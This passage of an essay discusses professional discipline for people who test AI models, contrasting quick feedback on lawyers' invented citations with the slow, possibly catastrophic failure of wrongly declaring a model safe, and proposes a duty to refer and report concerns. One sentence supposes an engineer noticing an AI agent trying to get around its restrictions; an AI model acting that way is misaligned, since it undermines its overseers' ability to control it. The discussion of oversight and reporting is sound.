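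Discipline also works differently for severe risks. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent can look it up the same day, the judge can impose a fine within months, and other lawyers read about it, so the profession learns from many small failures. A model tester who wrongly declares a model safe may not find out for years, and the mistake could be too large for anyone to learn from afterwards. A disciplinary panel would also have no reference for checking the tester's judgement, so it would have to ask other specialists, who may disagree.

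A profession could still give ordinary members a narrower duty to recognise when a question is beyond them and refer it to someone qualified. The Law Society already takes this approach to specialist advice in its climate guidance. An engineer who notices an agent trying to get around its restrictions would have to report it, even if they couldn't explain the behaviour. Such a duty would require a specialist to receive the report and some protection for the engineer.
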